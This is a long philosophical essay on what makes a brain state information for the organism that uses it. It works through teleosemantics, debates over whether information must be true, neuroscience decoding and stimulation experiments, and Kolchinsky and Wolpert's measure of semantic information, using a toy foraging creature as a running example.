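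Another response is to pick out the strongest dependence. Marius Usher proposed that a state represents dogs if dogs make the state more probable than anything else does, and the state makes dogs more probable than any other internal state does. This allows for errors, since a fox can sometimes activate a state that dogs activate more reliably. Artiga and Sebastián reply with the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that bees and droneflies each activate a predator's warning state 60% of the time, and that six in ten of these insects are droneflies. Then 60% of the warnings are false. On Usher's account, the state does not represent bees, because bees do not activate it more reliably than droneflies do. If bees evolved to look slightly different and so activated the state less often, the account would favour droneflies.

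It seems wrong to say that the state represents droneflies, because it would then be very hard to explain why the predator refuses to eat a harmless insect. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that statistical accounts must also appeal to functions, which teleosemantics uses to distinguish what a state is supposed to respond to from what it does respond to.

### General dependence and the single occasion

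For this account to work, a state must keep its content even when it is wrong. Dretske explains how with the example of a map. Blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to show where water is, and it still means water when a mapmaker puts a lake in the wrong place. Similarly, a child who has learned to recognise birds may point at an aeroplane and say "bird". The child's brain has produced another instance of a type of state that developed in response to birds, which misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird.

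The windy trials show why the use-based definition needs dependence of this general kind. On the 80 still trials, R would have pointed the other way if the food had been on the other side. On the 20 windy trials, R is right by luck ten times and wrong ten times. If the definition required R to depend on the food on each occasion, R would be information only on the still trials. It would have no content on the windy trials, so its ten failures would not be errors. Across all the trials, however, R pointing left raises the probability that the food is on the left from 0.5 to 0.9. Every instance of R pointing left can then have the same content, and R is false on about ten trials in a hundred.

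Taking the trials together brings back the reference class problem, because the choice of trials now affects what R represents as well as how much information it carries. In a place where the wind never dropped, R would point at random, so it would represent the food's side there only if the relevant trials were earlier ones, when the wind was calmer.

### Must information be true?

Some philosophers would accept that R misrepresents the food on those ten trials but deny that R is information on those trials. Dretske holds that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. In *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, Floridi (2010) defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true.

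One of Floridi's arguments uses a test from grammar. A male policeman is both male and a policeman, but a false policeman is not a policeman. Floridi thinks "false information" works like "false policeman", so false information is not information. Scarantino and Piccinini object that the test is circular, because the two sides disagree about whether "the earth has two moons" is both false and information. Lundgren adds that a false alarm is still an alarm. When two witnesses contradict each other, the jury has two pieces of information and can call them that before finding out which is true.

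Floridi also argues that negating every true sentence in a chemistry manuscript would destroy information, which would make no sense if false sentences were information too. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that the amount of information could stay the same while the original information disappeared. If someone replaced the chemistry with an equal amount of true biology, a chemist would lose just as much.

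A third argument concerns contradictions. If we measure the information in a statement by how many possibilities it excludes, a contradiction contains the most information, because it excludes all of them. Requiring information to be true removes this paradox, because contradictions are never true. Lundgren prefers to separate being information from being informative, and requires truth only for being informative. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, also question whether the paradox is real, and reject the truth requirement for any notion of information meant to explain human cognition.

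Lundgren also raises a paradox for Floridi's view that information must be true, using the sentence "This is not semantic information". On that view, if the sentence is true, it meets every condition for being information, which makes it false. If it is false, it is not information, which makes it true. This is awkward for Floridi, but self-referential sentences cause trouble for many definitions, so I would not rest the case on it.

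Part of the disagreement is about wording. Scarantino and Piccinini accept that a ringing doorbell carries the natural information *that* a visitor is at the door only if one is there. But they hold that it can carry information *about* a visitor being at the door even when nobody is, because the ringing still makes a visitor more probable. They don't require words, maps and other representations to be true in order to carry information, since psychologists and computer scientists regularly describe false content as information.

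If information must be true, R is information only on the 90 trials when it is right. On the other ten, R is not information, even though the same cells are active, the same muscles respond and the creature heads for food in the same way. This reading would require adding the word "true" to the use-based definition. If information can be false, R is information on all hundred trials, and its truth on 90 of them explains why those end in a meal. The second reading suits the definition better, because the creature responds in the same way whether R is true or false, and the response needs the same explanation. A defender of this reading could still follow Lundgren and keep "true information" as a narrower term.

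On the use-based definition, a true representation gives no information about a state it does not depend on. A watch that stopped exactly twelve hours ago shows the right time, but its hands do not vary with the time, so it gives no information about the time, true or false. Floridi, by contrast, says that someone who reads the watch is informed of the time but does not know it.

### Future, absent and imaginary things

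A weather forecast is information before anyone can tell whether it is true, which Lundgren counts as another point against the truth requirement. Forecasts also make it harder to explain how a representation depends on the state it represents, because tomorrow's rain does not exist yet and cannot cause today's forecast. Similarly, when a rat has learned that a bell precedes an electric shock, the shock cannot cause anything in the rat before it happens. But the bell raises the probability of a shock, as Scarantino notes, because the same apparatus produces both. So a definition that covers prediction has to allow dependence through a common cause.

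Absence is easier to explain. If certain cells are active when food is nearby and silent when it isn't, their silence depends on the absence of food, even though there is no food to cause it. Things that are past or out of sight are easier still, since a state can continue to depend on where the food was after the smell has gone.

Unicorns are a much harder case because no internal state can raise the probability of a unicorn if that probability is always zero, and no unicorn has ever caused a thought. A common suggestion is that the idea of a unicorn combines ideas of horses and horns, each of which depends on something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that this strategy has well-known difficulties, and that even some simple representations might refer to nothing real. A defender of the use-based definition could consistently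 accept that a thought about unicorns is a representation but deny that it is information about unicorns. Not every representation a system uses would then be information.

Plans reverse the direction of dependence. An architect's drawing represents a house that does not yet exist, and if the house is built as planned, it will depend on the drawing. Scarantino and Piccinini count instructions as information that is neither true nor false. The dependence condition, as it stands, does not cover such instructions.

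### An experiment on dependence beyond the senses

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, built the idea of representing what is out of sight into a measure. They wanted to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose internal states match the scene only because its sensor passes the scene on. They therefore define representation as the information that internal states M share with the environment E, beyond what the current sensor states S already supply:

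I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

The camera scores zero because its sensors determine its internal states.

The creature would also score zero if R depended on the food only through what the creature was smelling at that moment. If the smell vanished before the creature moved but R stayed the same, the score would be 0.531 bits. This measure is stricter than the use-based definition, which counts R as information in both cases. The use-based definition excludes the camera because the camera does nothing with its picture.

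To test whether representation in this sense develops when it is useful, Marstaller and colleagues evolved simulated agents that had to catch falling blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Each agent moved along the bottom row of a grid 20 squares wide and 20 high while a block fell diagonally towards it over 20 steps. The agent had four upward-looking sensors with a two-square blind spot in the middle, and only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identified the block unambiguously. It therefore had to compare what it sensed at different moments, which takes memory. With 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions, there were 80 different trials.

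Some agents had an artificial neural network as a controller, and others had a "Markov brain", which in this experiment was a network of logic gates. Both had four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes, and their wiring could evolve. The researchers ran evolution 200 times for each type, with 100 agents per population and 10,000 generations per run. Agents that made more correct decisions were more likely to leave offspring, which had random mutations. To calculate the measure, the researchers described the environment by four facts, each with two possible values: whether any sensor was active, which side of the agent the block was on, how big the block was and which way it was moving.

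On average, success and the measure rose over the generations for both types. Markov brains reached higher levels of each, and 18 of the 200 runs produced one that got all 80 trials right. The best neural network got 77 right. Among the final Markov brains, the more successful tended to score higher on the measure, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

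The evidence that representation correlates with success is good for one type of controller and weak for the other. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that memories were harder to form in their neural networks because each unit could only apply a smooth threshold to a weighted sum. They also mention an earlier experiment with networks whose wiring could not evolve, in which success rose while the measure of representation stayed roughly constant. Evidently, agents can improve at a task without representing more by this measure, at least up to a point.

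The timing of the dependence fits the task better. Internal states shared more information with the environment one step earlier than with the present environment, and still more with the environment two steps earlier, but less with the environment three steps earlier. An agent needs at least two steps to work out which way a block is moving, and must then act quickly. In the Markov brains, current sensor readings became better at predicting the next movement at first and then worse, which suggests that internal states were increasingly steering the agent.

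But the measure depends only on how often states occur together. A node that remembered the block's direction but affected nothing else would still raise the score, just as Q carries a full bit about the food without helping the creature find it. Marstaller and colleagues describe finding such nodes by forcing each node on or off and checking whether the agent does worse.

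## What it takes for a brain to use a representation

Marstaller and colleagues could force any node on or off because they had built the agents. Neuroscientists can rarely do this to a brain. More often they show an animal or a person a stimulus, record the activity that follows, and look for a statistical relationship between the two. This can establish that the activity depends on the stimulus, but other experiments are needed to find out whether the brain uses the activity.

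### Carrying, useful, usable, used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that researchers may mean when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry information about something by varying with it. The information may be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, meaning one that later stages of processing could read. And the system may actually use the state, so that it affects what happens downstream.

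Each of these can occur without the next. Suppose the activity of some cells in a rat's brain varies with the texture of a maze's walls while the rat looks for food. The cells carry information, but it doesn't help the rat find its way. It would become useful if the rat wanted to climb out. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, which is useful for many purposes, but no simple combination of those signals identifies it. Q, the creature's idle state, carries useful information in a very simple format, but the creature doesn't use it.

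Whether a representation's format is usable depends on the system that reads it. Baker and colleagues point out that an animal's visual system does eventually extract the identity of objects from retinal signals. When a rat sees a cat, its retinal activity depends on the cat, later stages of its brain respond to that activity, and their response helps the rat survive. Under the use-based definition, the retinal activity is therefore already information about the cat for the rat, although many neuroscientists would say that the brain represents cats only at a later stage, where a simple readout is possible.

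Baker and colleagues sort existing research into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information counts as a representation, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Machine learning researchers often use the word this way. Level 2 also requires the information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, a state is a representation only if it has downstream effects, such as contributing to a decision. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because they suit different research projects.

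The use-based definition belongs at Level 3, but it requires dependence and a goal as well as an effect, which is more than some Level 3 research asks for. An experimenter can show that a state drives behaviour without settling what the state is about. For example, the optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and helps produce the frog's snap at prey. After decades of work, researchers still disagree about whether what this response represents is closer to "frog food" or "small moving object".

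Level 3 and the use-based definition share a drawback. Someone might memorise a sentence in a foreign language by sound alone. The stored pattern doesn't contribute to their understanding until they learn the language, when it becomes valuable. Baker and colleagues think Level 2 handles such cases better because it covers states that could become useful. On the use-based definition, the stored pattern is not yet information about whatever the sentence describes.

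But Level 3 explains some errors better. A person who puts on prism glasses that swap left and right at first reaches to the wrong side of an object. Their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before, so nothing has gone wrong at Level 1. The mistake is in how the rest of the brain uses the signal, as with the reversed R.

### What decoding and comparison measure

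The usual test for useful information in a usable format is decoding. Researchers record brain activity while a subject views different images, such as faces and houses. They train a simple statistical model to predict from the activity which kind of image the subject was viewing, then test it on recordings not used in training. If the model does better than chance, the activity carries information about whether the subject was viewing a face or a house.

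Most of these models are linear, meaning they only add up weighted signals, on the reasoning that a neuron in the next area could do roughly the same in one step. Baker and colleagues note that this assumption can fail in two ways. A linear decoder may miss information that a single neuron could read, because neurons can perform some nonlinear operations. The decoder may also combine signals that no neuron receives together, because each neuron connects to relatively few others. Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information depends on the same kind of assumption about the reader.

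Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define more exactly what such tests establish. Let s be the feature of interest and r the neural response. Their first two measures divide the mutual information between them by different totals:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, and decoding accuracy is a common proxy for it. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that reflects the feature. For R and the food's side, both are 0.531 because each variable has an entropy of 1 bit. If the cells behind R also fired strongly or weakly at random, whichever way R pointed, the entropy of the response would double to 2 bits. Sensitivity would stay the same, but specificity would fall to 0.266.

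Neuroscientists also call specificity "coding efficiency". In *What kind of information is brain information?*, Rathkopf gives some standard estimates. An auditory neuron in a frog carries 133 bits per second about natural sounds at 90% efficiency, while a sensory neuron in a cricket carries 294 bits per second at 50% efficiency. The cricket's neuron carries more information, but half of its variability is unrelated to the stimulus.

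A third measure, invariance, concerns some other feature n:

invariance = H(r|n,s) / H(r|s)

The response's invariance to n equals 1 if n explains none of the variability that remains in the response once we know s. For the creature, n could be the wind. When we know the food's side, R has 0.469 bits of uncertainty left. When we also know whether the wind is blowing, only 0.2 bits are left, since R is random on a fifth of the trials and certain on the rest. R's invariance to wind is therefore 0.2/0.469, or about 0.43. By contrast, a good neural representation of a face stays the same when the face's position or lighting changes.

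Researchers also use representational similarity analysis to compare patterns of response. Pohl and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical subject who looks at 30 ripe and 30 unripe apples. For every pair of apples, the researcher calculates how much a brain area's responses to the two apples differ. If the responses differ much more between a ripe and an unripe apple than between two apples of the same kind, the area is sensitive to ripeness. The researcher can then compare the table of differences with the table for another area, another species or an artificial network, even though their individual cells or units do not correspond.

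Both methods can miss information in the brain. De-Wit and colleagues describe a study by Dubois, Berker and Tsao of an area where individual neurons respond differently to different faces. A decoder using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, could not distinguish the faces. Neurons that respond most to different faces are probably so evenly mixed that every voxel gives much the same response to each face. Even when the methods find information, neither shows that any part of the brain uses it.

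### The experimenter as receiver

De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) discuss this gap in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* They argue that most neuroimaging researchers implicitly treat the experimenter as the receiver of the brain's signals, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can receive.

Their simplest example is a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. In one design, the heater stays on for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater between on and off. The effect of a pulse therefore depends on the design and, in the second design, on whether the heater is already on. Someone who measured only the current could not work out how it would affect the heater.

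The same difficulty arises in the primary visual cortex, V1, where many cells respond to edges at particular angles. An fMRI voxel there, about 3 millimetres on each side, contains some 40,000 neurons that respond to different angles. Kamitani and Tong found that many voxels have a slight bias towards one angle, although researchers had long assumed that the neurons' responses would average out. Their decoder could identify the angle a person was looking at by combining these weak biases across V1. But a neuron in V2, the next visual area, receives input from only a small region of V1, so it is doubtful that any V2 neuron could combine the signals as the decoder did.

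V1 also contains a map, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. An experimenter can see from the map where an object is, but no other part of the brain views V1 from outside, and it is unclear how two cells being side by side could affect cells elsewhere. De-Wit and colleagues cite patients whose maps appear normal but whose spatial vision is poor. One, DF, has great difficulty judging where objects are relative to each other. Another, AG, has lost a large part of the visual field. People with amblyopia, or "lazy eye", can have an intact map for the weak eye and still perceive space badly through it.

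These cases show that an experimenter can read a position from V1 that the patient cannot report or act on. They are weaker evidence about healthy brains, because damage beyond V1 might prevent a patient from using a map that other people rely on, just as cutting the creature's motor nerves would leave R intact but useless.

One way to narrow the gap is to compare the decoder's mistakes with the participant's. De-Wit and colleagues report an fMRI study by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) in which participants sorted objects into three shape categories. The researchers could decode the category from several visual areas. In one of them, the lateral occipital cortex, the decoder tended to make the same mistakes as the participant on the same trials. In the early visual areas that contain maps, its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher concluded that only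 some of the decodable patterns are "read out" in performing the task.

This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, because both areas carried the information but the errors matched the behaviour in only one. It does not rule out a role for the early areas, which supply most of the input to later visual processing. They may use a code that the decoder did not capture, or later stages may transform their signals so much that errors at one stage no longer match errors at the other. The match also does not prove that activity in the lateral occipital cortex caused the answers. Pohl and colleagues stress that observation alone cannot exclude an unrecorded cause that affects both the activity and the behaviour. In one of their examples, activity spreads from an area that the brain uses to one that it does not. A decoder would succeed in both areas, and its errors could match the subject's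 in both.

De-Wit and colleagues accept the experimenter as a legitimate receiver for some purposes, such as finding out whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. But they also claim that information is never objective and exists only for some receiver. This goes too far, as Nizami's similar conclusion did, because a correlation exists whether or not anything in the brain can use it.

### Changing the activity

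Pohl and colleagues add a fourth dimension, functionality, to sensitivity, specificity and invariance. A response is functional if later processes that rely on information about the feature get it from that response. This is a causal claim, so the best test is to change the response and observe what follows.

The standard example comes from the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex where clusters of neurons fire most for motion in one direction, their preferred direction. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to watch a field of moving dots and judge its overall direction. The monkeys answered by moving their eyes to one of the targets, and a correct answer earned them a drink, as the review *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains. The researchers recorded which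 direction the neurons at a site preferred, then passed a weak current through an electrode at that site while the monkey watched the dots. The current biased the monkey's judgements towards the neurons' preferred direction.

This result is convincing because the current shifted the monkeys' answers in the direction that the recordings predicted, as if the dots had contained more motion that way. If the current had merely distracted the monkeys, they would have made more mistakes of every kind. The result links the two halves of the use-based definition, because the activity of the same cells depends on motion and influences what the monkey reports about it.

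Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) stimulated MT while letting monkeys answer whenever they were ready. The current made choices of the preferred direction faster and choices of the opposite direction slower, so it affected the timing even when it didn't change the answer. It would not have had this effect if it had simply triggered an eye movement. They inferred that the brain compares the evidence for the two directions and lets it build up until it reaches a threshold. Hanks (2006) found that stimulating area LIP, whose activity appears to track this build-up, also influenced both the choices and the time they took.

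Sites that carry information about direction don't necessarily contribute equally to a monkey's judgment of it. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports experiments at 102 sites in three monkeys. Many neurons in MT also respond to disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. The monkeys only had to judge direction, but the effect of the electrical current depended on how strongly the neurons at the site were tuned to disparity. Decoding direction might therefore work equally well at two sites and not reveal that the monkey relied on one more than the other.

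Stimulation shows that activity can influence a judgement, but not whether the judgement normally needs that activity. Lesions and temporary inactivation test whether it does. Pohl and colleagues cite Newsome and Paré (1988), who damaged MT chemically in monkeys, and Beckers and Hömberg (1992), who used magnetic pulses to suppress V5, the corresponding area in people. Both interventions impaired motion perception specifically. With these results added to the stimulation experiments, the evidence that brains use MT to judge motion is about as strong as any in neuroscience.

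However, most interventions are crude. A lesion removes every signal in an area, so it cannot show whether the rest of the brain was using the neurons' firing rate, the timing of their firing or the pattern across the population. De-Wit and colleagues recommend experiments that change one candidate signal at a time and observe how a particular receiver responds. In their best example, van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded from V1 and V4, a later visual area, and found that signals travelled from V1 to V4 at high frequencies and from V4 to V1 at low ones. Inducing high-frequency activity in V1 increased activity in V4, and inducing low-frequency activity in V4 increased activity in V1.

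In the MT studies, the user of the representation is the monkey, which makes a judgement to get a drink, while in the last study it is another part of the brain. Baker and colleagues define the user as whatever process or entity receives the representation and performs the task in question. This definition doesn't require a little person inside the head who reads the signals. It also allows for use without any behaviour, as when a person keeps a telephone number in mind but never needs to dial it. But whether the brain counts as using a representation then depends on which task we choose. Rathkopf thinks the choice is especially difficult for single neurons, because most of them contribute so little to any one action that we can't say which of the animal's goals their firing serves.

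### What researchers mean by "represents"

The evidence suggests that neuroscientists don't already reserve "represents" for states that the brain uses, and so that the definition would do more than make their practice explicit. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read about brain activity that followed the sight of faces or other objects, and rated several descriptions of it on a seven-point scale. Most participants believed that cognition involves representations. Yet the neuroscientists and psychologists, on average, neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented what the person saw. They agreed more readily that the brain responded to it, processed it or carried information about it.

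In one part of the survey, some participants learned only that a brain area responded to faces, while others also learned that it belonged to a wider network for recognising them. Favela and Machery found no evidence that the extra information made participants more willing to say "represents". In another part, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the claim that the area had misrepresented the house, although most philosophers regard the possibility of error as essential to representation.

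The network result is only weak evidence that researchers don't care about use. A diagram of connections suggests that other areas might use the signal, but nobody in the story had stimulated or silenced the area to test this. Researchers who require an intervention as evidence of use could reasonably have ignored the diagram.

An earlier survey had somewhat different results. For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) wrote to 266 researchers who had published studies on place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, or on patterns in fMRI data. He received 102 answers. The definitions varied widely, but Vilarroya thinks most respondents would accept that a neural representation is a pattern of activity that stands for some feature of the environment "in the internal workings of the brain". Some also worried about patterns that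 inform the experimenter but are of no use to the animal.

At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about the level at which they thought about representation and the level at which they published. Some thought at Level 3 and published at Level 2, but nobody did the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result fits the state of the evidence, in which decoding is common and good interventions are hard to do.

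### Is causal use enough?

Suppose an experimenter has established that R depends on the food, that scrambling R ruins the creature's search, and that the creature needs to eat. Ramsey would deny that this makes R a representation. *Representation Reconsidered* (Ramsey 2007) asks what a state has to do in a physical system to function as a representation, and calls this the job description challenge. An adequate answer has to make the state's content relevant to how the system uses it. If a biologist called a structure in some organ a pump, but all it did was absorb a chemical, the biologist would be misdescribing it. Ramsey thinks it is a similar mistake to call a state a representation when it is only a relay, meaning that it merely passes on the effect of a cause.

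Ramsey criticizes what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, explains that this notion is supposed to justify saying that cells in V1 represent edges and that a mechanism in the Venus flytrap represents prey. But a gun's trigger regularly and reliably moves the firing pin, so the firing pin would represent the state of the trigger. By the same reasoning, smoke would represent fire, and rusting iron would represent water and oxygen.

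The use-based definition excludes some of these examples. Nothing in a burning forest responds to the smoke in order to further a goal of the forest, and the same is true of the rust. The firing pin is harder to exclude, because the cartridge responds to it and the gun goes off as the shooter intended. A defender can reply that the goal belongs to the shooter, not the gun, but this reply doesn't work for the flytrap. An insect changes the state of the plant's trigger mechanism, the trap closes in response, and the plant gets food. The flytrap therefore meets all three conditions, and so does R, which might seem just as much a relay.

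According to Sprevak's review of the book, Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists could redescribe most of their supposed representations as relays or dispositions and carry on much as before. Ramsey makes an exception for internal models that work like maps. Akagi finds the firing pin example compelling but suggests a different lesson, that cognitive scientists may not really apply the receptor notion and may look for something more than a reliable cause before they speak of representation.

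One candidate for the missing element is independence from the stimulus, which Vilarroya found in the literature and in some of the survey replies, and calls self-containment. A pattern of activity should be able to function when the thing it represents is absent, as in memory or planning, whereas the firing pin does nothing comparable when no one touches the trigger. Researchers could test for self-containment by activating the pattern artificially and checking whether it contributes to the animal's inferences as it would if the thing were there. Baker and colleagues make the related point that when behaviour involves only what the senses are currently detecting, we may be able to explain it by tracing causes between the animal and its surroundings. That is much harder when a mouse's place cells fire in a sequence that corresponds to a route it has never taken.

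Persistence alone would not be enough. An R that outlasted the smell of the food would meet the standard that Marstaller and colleagues set, but a fuse, which is only a slow relay, also keeps burning after someone removes the match.

Another candidate is independence from any particular response. For Ward (2026), a directive state, which guides what a system does, is a representation only if it can be decoupled from particular behaviours. The flytrap's mechanism seems to fail this test, since it only closes the trap. In the original creature, R always leads to a turn, so "the food is on the left" and "turn left" describe it equally well. Suppose instead that R led a hungry creature to approach the food, a well-fed one to stay where it was and remember the place, and a parent to call its young to that side. Several consumers would then use R in different ways, and only the food's location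 would make all their responses appropriate. Describing R as a trigger for turning left would leave this out.

Experiments can look for such flexibility. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes stimulation of MSTd, an area that responds to the patterns of visual motion an animal experiences as it moves. The researchers applied a current of 20 or 40 microamps on a random half of the trials. At one site, the current made a monkey more likely to report clockwise rotation in one task and rightward motion in another, the site's preferred direction in each case. Activity there could evidently lead to different responses in different tasks, but the monkey was judging motion in both, so the range of uses was narrow.

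Having many effects is not sufficient either. The main switch in a house controls the lights, the heating and the oven without representing anything to them. The flexible creature differs in that its consumers combine R with other states, such as hunger, and their different responses all suit the food's location. This is a matter of degree, so it is awkward as a condition that a state either meets or fails.

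The use-based definition requires neither kind of independence. If its defenders added either requirement, the original R would no longer be information for the creature, even though the creature would starve without it. It seems better to accept that the flytrap has information about its prey in a very limited way, and to treat independence from stimulus and response as signs of more sophisticated use. Ramsey's complaint about the word "representation" is still fair, because in such simple cases the word adds little to a description of what the state depends on, what responds to it and what the response achieves.

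## Where the goal comes from and how information for a goal is measured

When a flytrap catches an insect, we count it as a success because the plant needs food. The use-based definition also needs a standard of success, which might come from one of three sources. Someone outside the system may assign it a goal, an observer may ascribe a goal to it because this predicts what it does, or the system may have its own goal because it has to keep itself going. The choice affects whether "R is information for the creature" is a fact about the creature or partly about whoever says it.

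### Assigned, ascribed and intrinsic goals

Economists, engineers and statisticians usually assign the goal. They choose a quantity such as profit or prediction error, and value information by how much it improves the score. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves an exact result about agents with assigned rewards. Suppose an agent chooses among m actions in each of n situations. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the agent's environment, and then learns which choices are optimal there, gains n log₂ m bits about it. This holds for a very broad class of rewards. With two situations and two actions, the observer would gain 2 bits. But the observer gets these bits by assuming that the agent always chooses optimally, and the agent may have no use for them.

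Even when someone else assigns a creature's goal, whether something helps the creature reach it is a matter of fact. If the goal is to find food, R helps the creature and Q does not, no matter who checks. But an experimenter who wanted the creature to lose weight would count the same meals as failures, and nothing about the creature would show which standard was correct. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that information defined by an assigned goal has meaning for the scientist and not for the system.

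Ascribed goals depend on the observer in a different way. Dennett recommended predicting some systems from the "intentional stance", treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes the test as whether this stance predicts behaviour better than physical laws applied to the system's parts. Whether the stance improves a prediction is a matter of fact, but it depends on the predictor. Someone who could calculate the path of every molecule in a creature would not predict its behaviour any better by supposing that it wanted food.

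The same paper proposes asking instead whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that a test of this kind can rule out very little. In its framework, an interpreter imagines an environment with a hidden success signal and asks whether the system's behaviour maximises the chance that success occurs at least once. Every system passes for some imagined environment, though it may be a trivial one, and most pass for several.

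McGregor and colleagues consider this a strength, because they regard a goal as something an observer may choose to attribute, but it is a problem for the use-based definition. Suppose the creature always moved away from the side R indicated. It might want food and believe that R indicates the side without it, or want to avoid food and believe that R indicates the side with it. Its behaviour is optimal on both readings, but going hungry is a failure only on the first.

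A bacterium that stops finding food will decay, regardless of what anyone wants from it or finds convenient to say about it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore base meaning on self-maintenance, much as MacKay appealed to an animal's needs. Of the three sources of goals, self-maintenance offers the best hope of making information an objective property of the system.

### Measuring information by scrambling it

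Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide the world into a system X and its environment Y. A joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of their initial states. The two then interact for a chosen time τ, after which a viability function V measures how well the system has maintained its existence. For V, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's final state.

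They chose entropy because far more arrangements of a living thing's atoms are dead than alive. They cite an estimate that, for the bacterium *E. coli*, the possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A bacterium whose atoms could be in almost any arrangement is therefore almost certainly dead. But low entropy does not guarantee life. Researchers who know which states count as alive could instead use the probability that the system is in one of them.

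To find out what the system's information contributes, Kolchinsky and Wolpert replace the starting distribution with p(x)p(y). Each state of the system and each state of the environment is as probable as before, but the pairing between them is now random. The value of the information is the resulting difference in viability:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

If we swapped rocks between fields, they would be in much the same condition a year later. If we moved hurricanes to other stretches of warm sea, they would be about as intact after an hour. But birds that had hidden food and remembered where would be more likely to die if we moved them to a randomly chosen forest, so their information has a high value.

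A system may also have correlations that make no difference to it. In one example, a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains its food and another 1,000 bits about features of the environment that do not affect its viability. To separate the useful bit from the rest, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information. They sort the environment's states into groups and let the system's state depend only on the group. Of all the groupings that leave viability unchanged, they choose the one that preserves the least mutual information. The amount it preserves is the system's semantic information, here 1 bit. Semantic efficiency is this amount divided by the total mutual information, here 1/1,001.

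They also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations. The food is equally likely to be in any of them and the agent knows where it is, so the agent has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about the food's location. The agent walks towards the food and eats once it is at most one location away. If the food is in any of the three middle locations, the agent can eat immediately, so those three locations can form one group. The groups then have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.6.

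The value of the agent's information after five steps is 22.1 bits, but this figure depends heavily on the assumption in the model that death has an entropy of 100 bits. When the pairing is random, about 24% of the agents never get near the food and starve. Halving the entropy assigned to death would therefore roughly halve the value, without changing the amount of semantic information.

The amount of information and its value can also differ enormously in physical terms. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of energy in one of two places. At room temperature, acquiring the 1 bit about its location requires at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. A system without that bit would miss half a million joules on average.

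### The creature's semantic information

In a simplified version for the creature, V is its success rate in finding food. Scrambling R cuts V from 90% to 50%, so R's information is worth 40 percentage points, while Q's is worth nothing. Together the two states carry 1 bit about the food's side. Scrambling Q leaves R's 0.531 bits and doesn't change V, but any scrambling of R would lower V. So 0.531 of the 1 bit is semantic, and the efficiency is 0.531.

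This differs from Kolchinsky and Wolpert's procedure, which groups states of the environment. The creature's environment has only two states, food on the left and food on the right. Merging them cuts success to 50%, so the procedure would keep them apart and count the whole bit as semantic, including the part that only Q carries. It removes information about irrelevant facts, but not an idle state's information about a relevant fact. To apply the use-based definition, we have to scramble the internal states separately.

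Scrambling one state at a time can also mislead. If the creature had a backup that took over whenever R failed, scrambling either R or the backup alone would make no difference, and we might conclude that the creature used neither. An experimenter would have to scramble them together as well.

### When information does harm

If we rewire the creature to move away from the side R indicates, it succeeds only 10% of the time, as with the reversed R. Scrambling R would raise this to 50%, so the value of its information is −40 percentage points. The amount of information is still 0.531 bits, because the amount depends on whether scrambling changes success, not on the direction of the change. Kolchinsky and Wolpert found the same pattern when they made their simulated agent walk away from the food. The agent still had 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information was −13.7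 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard negative value as a way for semantic information to misrepresent the world. But misrepresentation in the usual sense can happen on a single occasion, as when the original creature's R is false even though its value is positive overall. They also define the content of an individual state, but as a probability distribution. When R points left, its content is that the food is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1, and finding the food on the right does not make that false.

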